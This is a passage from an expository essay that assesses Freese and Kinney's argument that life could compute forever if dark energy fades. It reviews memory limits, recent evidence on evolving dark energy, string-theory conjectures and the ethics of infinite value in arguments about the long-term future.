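Even a society that overcame all these problems might run out of new thoughts. Freese and Kinney acknowledged that acceleration carries any extra building material out of reach, so a system that starts finite stays finite. They concluded that it could perform infinitely many computations but store only a finite number of memories.

A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. A deterministic machine with no other memory and no new input must return to an earlier state within 2^N steps, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. Even a machine with 1,000 bits could pass through about 10^301 states before repeating one. At one step per unit of subjective time, a machine following Dyson's schedule would not take that many steps until the universe was about 10^1,130 times its present age.

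Randomness could keep the machine from repeating an exact cycle, but it would not add any states. The machine might pass through the same states in new sequences forever, but it would have too little memory to recognise a sufficiently long sequence as new.

A machine that repeats the same cycle of states could in principle run without erasing anything, because each state in the cycle has exactly one predecessor. Once it had nothing new to compute, it would therefore avoid the energy dissipation that erasure requires. Krauss and Starkman allowed for this possibility by limiting their conclusion to life that does more than endlessly reshuffle the same data. A real machine would still have to correct its errors, which involves erasure.

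Freese and Kinney inferred from finite memory that life may be immortal while every individual is mortal. Hal Finney disagreed in a mailing list reply in May 2002. Finney (2002) argued that an individual could live forever but could have only a finite number of experiences, and that the same would be true of life as a whole.

Finney's version follows more closely from the premise, because a limit on memory restricts what an individual can remember, not how long it can keep running. Freese and Kinney's conclusion also assumes that people cease to exist once they have lost their earlier memories. Even then, a finite system can produce only a finite number of distinct individuals, so replacing old people with new ones would not produce endless novelty.

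In a second message, Finney complained that Freese and Kinney had not addressed Krauss and Starkman's general argument. The complaint is only partly fair, because Freese and Kinney did answer the part about the ground state, though not the parts about alarm clocks, breakdowns and loss of thermal contact.

Escaping repetition requires a memory that keeps growing, but the growth can be very slow. Sandberg calculated that memory must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of computational steps. Dyson had already proposed an analog memory whose capacity would grow as log t, because he thought immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory". One of his examples was the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more and more digits as the stars moved apart. This example fails in an accelerating universe because the expansion carries distant stars out of view.

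Dyson's dust cloud could serve as the memory instead. The number of states available to each grain grows as L^(3/2), so on Dyson's schedule each grain would gain nearly two bits of capacity whenever the age of the universe increased tenfold. A cloud of many grains would gain more than Sandberg's minimum. The cloud would still have to read and write those bits with ever greater precision, and nobody has shown how it could.

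Barrow and Hervik's pessimism about quintessence concerns civilizations that need a continuing supply of energy, so it does not add to these objections. They also stated it as an expectation, without doing calculations for particular quintessence models.

Freese and Kinney also listed speculative ways around the limit on resources, including wormholes to distant regions, universes made in a laboratory, and a cosmos that contracts and begins again, though life in a new cycle might remember nothing of the old one.

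## What the result adds to arguments about the value of the long-term future

Freese and Kinney's paper is about physics, but its conclusion could serve as a step in an argument about ethics. That argument has four premises:

- (a) dark energy fades to nothing;
- (b) if it does, life can go on computing without end;
- (c) endless computation has unlimited value;
- (d) what people do now affects whether it happens.

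Together these claims seem to make even a slight improvement in humanity's chance of survival worth more than any finite good. Freese and Kinney argue only for (b), and how to build a body, a clock and a memory that last is still an unsolved problem. The other three claims need support from astronomy and philosophy.

### The evidence that dark energy is changing

Astronomers test whether dark energy changes by reconstructing how fast the universe expanded in the past. Type Ia supernovae help because they all reach nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness gives their distance. Baryon acoustic oscillations, a regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies, provide a second measure of distance, and the microwave background provides a third from the early universe. Most analyses then fit the formula

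w = w0 + wa(1 - a)

where the scale factor a equals 1 today. The present value of w is w0, and wa describes how it changes. A cosmological constant has w0 = -1 and wa = 0.

Interest rose in March 2025 with results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Analysts combined its second data release with the microwave background and one of three supernova catalogues. A changing w fitted the data better than a cosmological constant by 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ departure about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, about one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery.

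Astronomers have since reanalysed all three catalogues. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) review the changes and merge two of the catalogues into a sample of 2,884 supernovae called Unite.

| Supernova catalogue | Original result with DESI's second release | After reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |
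| Unite | – | 3.3σ |

The catalogues now agree much better, at a little above 3σ, but the strongest of the original results has lost a full σ. That drop came from a recalibration that moved the supernova results themselves by less than 0.2σ. The significance therefore depends heavily on how the different kinds of data combine, and it also depends on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, puts the odds for Unite's changing dark energy over a cosmological constant at only about 3 to 2.

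The signal does not come from supernovae alone. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used the full Dark Energy Survey, which also measures how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends their light. They found a 2.2σ departure from a cosmological constant with the survey's own data and 3.0σ after adding DESI and the microwave background, which fell to 2.6σ without the supernovae. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, found 2.4σ without the microwave background, mostly from the distance measurements. These results share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

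Critics have also questioned the DESI measurements. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026) tests how well each model predicts data held back from the fit. By this test, the supernovae give little reason to prefer changing dark energy, and the support from galaxy spacing comes entirely from one group of luminous red galaxies. Those galaxies cannot be the whole explanation, because Abbott and colleagues still found a 2.8σ preference for changing dark energy without DESI's measurements. But *DDELenS* (2026) notes that combining DESI's data with detailed clustering data from an older galaxy survey weakens or eliminates the preference, even with supernovae included.

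Cosmologists disagree about what to conclude. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh says she is very convinced by DESI's result. George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge thinks the DESI team's interpretation is wrong, and his confidence in this exceeds the odds of 50,000 to 1 that the team quotes against a fluke. Those odds correspond roughly to the original 4.2σ, not to the newer figures.

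The Euclid space telescope should provide a further test. Its first main data release, in November 2026, contains images, spectra and catalogues of about a billion objects, but Aussel (2026) says in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* that the products needed for cosmology will follow in June 2027. In *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, telescoper (2026) therefore expects no official cosmology results from this release before mid-2027.

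### What a firm detection would leave open

Popular accounts sometimes describe weakening dark energy as a slowing expansion, which can mean either that H is falling or that the expansion is decelerating. H is already falling, and would be even with a cosmological constant. As Davis (2026) explains in *The Expanding Universe*, the expansion can accelerate while H declines, because H is the fractional rate of growth. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration continues. Unite's best fit is also consistent with acceleration, since averaging over matter and dark energy gives a present w of about -0.60, well below the -1/3 needed. The prospects for endless life depend on whether H eventually falls to zero or levels off.

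The fitted formula is a convenient summary of the past, but there is no reason to trust it over trillions of years. Unite's best-fit values are w0 = -0.861 and wa = -0.60. If the formula continued to hold, w would rise without limit, and acceleration would end before distances had doubled. By the time distances had grown about fourfold, w would pass +1, which is impossible for an ordinary field with positive potential energy.

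The best fits also don't match any of the quintessence fields that Freese and Kinney studied. With Unite's values, w was below -1 until about 3.5 billion years ago and has been above it since. Abbott and colleagues point out that a simple model with a single field cannot cross -1. Crossing it would require something more complicated, such as a field that interacts with dark matter or a change to the law of gravity. If w is held constant instead, as in Freese and Kinney's first case, Unite and the other data give -1.002 ± 0.017. But the microwave background then conflicts with the supernova and galaxy data, so Camilleri and colleagues advise caution about that figure.

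If better data showed that dark energy is a weakening field, its long-term effect would depend on the energy at which the field settled or towards which it kept falling.

If that energy is positive, however small, the temperature floor returns. With a millionth of today's dark energy density, H would level off at a thousandth of the value it would otherwise reach, and the horizon temperature at about 2 × 10^-33 K. The Sun's mass could then support a society of humanity's complexity for up to 6 × 10^69 moments, up from 6 × 10^66 but still finite.

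If the energy is zero, H falls to zero and Dyson's scheme can work. A field that keeps falling towards zero forever may keep the expansion accelerating, as in Freese and Kinney's examples. If the field settles at zero, the acceleration ends and the conditions Dyson originally assumed return.

If the energy is negative, it eventually cancels the thinning energy of matter. Expansion stops, H falls through zero, and the universe collapses. Life then has only a finite time, whereas Dyson's scheme needs H to approach zero slowly. Schilling describes such a collapse as a remote possibility raised by the new data.

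The three outcomes can have identical histories up to now, because they differ only in a part of the potential that the field has not reached. More precise measurements of the past can rule out particular models, but choosing between the outcomes requires a theory of the whole potential.

### A conjecture that acceleration must end

String theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, might supply one. Rudelius has proposed a "Strong de Sitter Conjecture", under which no universe can accelerate forever by letting a field run off towards infinite values. In four dimensions of space and time, and in units where 8πG = 1, it requires the slope of the potential to satisfy

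|∇V| ≥ √2 V

far out in the field's range. For an exponential potential, V proportional to e^(-λφ), the equation of state is w = -1 + λ²/3. Setting λ to √2 gives w = -1/3, exactly the boundary between accelerating and decelerating expansion.

The conjecture would rule out Freese and Kinney's quintessence potentials as permanent sources of acceleration. For V proportional to φ^n, the slope divided by V is |n|/φ, which shrinks towards zero as the field grows. With n = -4, the potential violates the conjecture once φ exceeds about 2.8. The conjecture also excludes exponential potentials that give a constant w below -1/3. It does not directly cover Cardassian expansion, which changes the law of expansion instead of adding a field.

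The conjecture could benefit life, though. If the potential falls to zero steeply enough for the expansion to slow down, there is no permanent event horizon. Light can eventually travel between any two objects carried along by the expansion, and the entropy an observer can reach grows without limit. A society might then gain new supplies, which is impossible in Freese and Kinney's universes, although collecting distant matter is much harder than receiving its light. The conjecture would rule out two of the paper's examples, but the paper's hopeful conclusion would still hold for different physical reasons.

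This result does not guarantee a good ending, because it applies only far out in the field's range. Rudelius notes that string theorists generally expect a state with positive vacuum energy, like a cosmological constant, to last a long time and then decay as a bubble of lower energy forms and spreads. If the energy inside the bubble is negative, the bubble soon collapses. If it is zero, expansion may continue inside, but nothing suggests that a society in the old state would survive the change.

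The conjecture is also unproved. Many string-theory models satisfy it. Rudelius discusses apparent counterexamples. In some, a potential looks too shallow because the calculation follows only one direction in which the fields can move. In others, expansion does accelerate, but the calculation becomes unreliable after a finite time.

### What a temperature floor costs

The aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković illustrates the difference between a cosmological constant and fading dark energy numerically. They suggested that advanced civilizations might be invisible because they are dormant, saving their energy for a colder era. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the same store of energy would allow about 10^30 times as many erasures near the horizon temperature as it would today.

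Under a cosmological constant, a civilization reaches that factor after about a trillion years and gains nothing by waiting longer. With a constant w of -0.9, the gain has no upper limit, but space expands more slowly, so the microwave background takes roughly 3 × 10^15 years to cool by a factor of 10^30. It reaches the horizon temperature only after about 2 × 10^16 years, when both are near 10^-35 K and the gain is about 2 × 10^35. After that, the gain grows in proportion to time. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's objection that a civilization may not need to wait for a colder sky applies in both cases.

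### Whether endless computation has unlimited value

An unlimited number of computations has unlimited value only if the later ones keep adding enough value. Freese and Kinney accept that memory is finite, which makes this doubtful, because a society with finite memory must eventually repeat itself.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses the value of repetition in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*. He imagines a goldfish that circles its pool and forgets each lap, so each one delights it as if it were the first. It remains an open question whether the millionth lap adds any good to the world that the first lap did not.

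Someone who thinks pleasure is good whenever it occurs will count each pleasure in full, even if it repeats one the being has forgotten, so the total value grows forever. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom defended the related claim that two brains in identical states have twice as much experience as one. His claim is about the amount of experience, and drawing a conclusion about value requires a further judgement.

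Someone who values discovery, achievement or variety will reach a different total. A finite memory can hold only finitely many distinct thoughts, so their combined value is finite if repeats count for nothing. If repeats count for something, but less each time, the total can be finite or infinite. If each occurrence of a thought is worth half as much as the one before, an infinite series is worth only twice as much as the first occurrence. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total grows without limit, but after 10^100 occurrences it is only about 231 times the value of the first.

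Premise (c) also assumes that the endless life is a good one. A society could survive forever while repeating a cycle with more suffering than happiness, and the same addition would then give unlimited disvalue.

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that the value people can affect is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They reason that the speed of light limits how much of the universe anyone can reach, and that a finite region with finite energy can hold only finite information. They add that a physical mind has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many degrees of better and worse.

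Freese and Kinney's result challenges the physical part of Manheim and Sandberg's argument, because it means that finite resources need not limit the number of moments. A limit on the states a society can occupy does not limit how often it can occupy them. To show that total value is finite, Manheim and Sandberg need either a minimum temperature or the view that repetition eventually stops adding value. The change in cosmology does not affect their point about minds, but that point persuades only those who think value depends on what some mind can represent. If a happy moment is good in itself, the total value of such moments can exceed any number that the people living through them could write down.

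### Why infinite stakes do not settle a choice

Present choices could clearly prevent endless life by causing extinction this century, but it is less clear whether they could secure it. Suppose each century carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The chance of surviving a billion centuries is then about e^-1000, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The chance of surviving forever is positive only if the risk per century shrinks fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite amount. Reducing a risk today therefore improves the chance of endless life only if later generations keep their own risks shrinking that fast.

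Even if they can, unlimited value breaks the usual method of comparing options. The expected value of a gamble is the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Let one policy give a one-in-a-million chance of endless life and another a one-in-a-billion chance:

10^-6 × ∞ = ∞

10^-9 × ∞ = ∞

The first policy is a thousand times more likely to succeed, but both have infinite expected value, as does any policy that leaves some chance of endless life, including doing nothing. If there is also some chance of endless misery, the sum contains both plus and minus infinity and is undefined. The premise meant to make survival overwhelmingly important therefore removes the reason to prefer a safer policy to a riskier one.

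Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, analysed both this paralysis and a second problem, fanaticism, in which any chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs any guaranteed finite good. He found drawbacks in every remedy he examined. One remedy uses hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic to include infinite quantities of different sizes. If endless life is worth an infinite hyperreal number Ω, the two policies are worth Ω/10^6 and Ω/10^9, and the first is a thousand times better. This restores the comparison but leaves the fanaticism, since Ω/10^9 still exceeds every finite number. Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid fanaticism, but someone would have to choose a cutoff, and a real reduction in risk might fall below it.

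Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more hopeful. They argue that there are reasonable ways to extend adding up value to infinite futures, many of which still support the usual arguments for giving the far future great weight. One way is to compare running totals and see which option is ahead from some date onwards. The policy with a one-in-a-million chance ranks higher on this test because its expected total is a thousand times its rival's at every date.

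Running totals of value also show how strange the fanatical conclusion is. Suppose value is proportional to subjective time and a society follows Dyson's schedule, on which subjective time grows as t^(1/4). One option is a one-in-a-billion chance of this endless life. The other is the certainty of a good but finite future, worth as much as the endless life would have accumulated by some given age of the universe. The gamble's expected value matches the finite future's only once the endless life would have accumulated a billion times as much, when the universe is 10^36 times that age. If we consider only which option is eventually ahead, we still choose the gamble.

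### The case that needs no infinity

The best-known argument for the importance of the far future avoids these problems because its numbers are finite. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He took the local supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars, each able to power computers performing 10^42 operations per second, and assumed that a human mind needs 10^17. That gives 10^38 minds running at once, or roughly 10^38 lives lost with every century of delay. If only biological people count, with 10^10 around each star, the figure is still 10^23.

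Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay of ten million years. Critics can dispute his estimates or deny that failing to create happy people is a loss, but neither objection depends on the equation of state of dark energy. The argument depends on stars shining for billions of years, which they will also do under a cosmological constant. It compares finite quantities, so a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival is worth a thousand times as much as a one-in-a-billion improvement.

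Freese and Kinney's paper adds little to arguments about the value of the long-term future, and its small citation count does not suggest a large influence elsewhere. Many of the ideas now associated with endless life come from Dyson.
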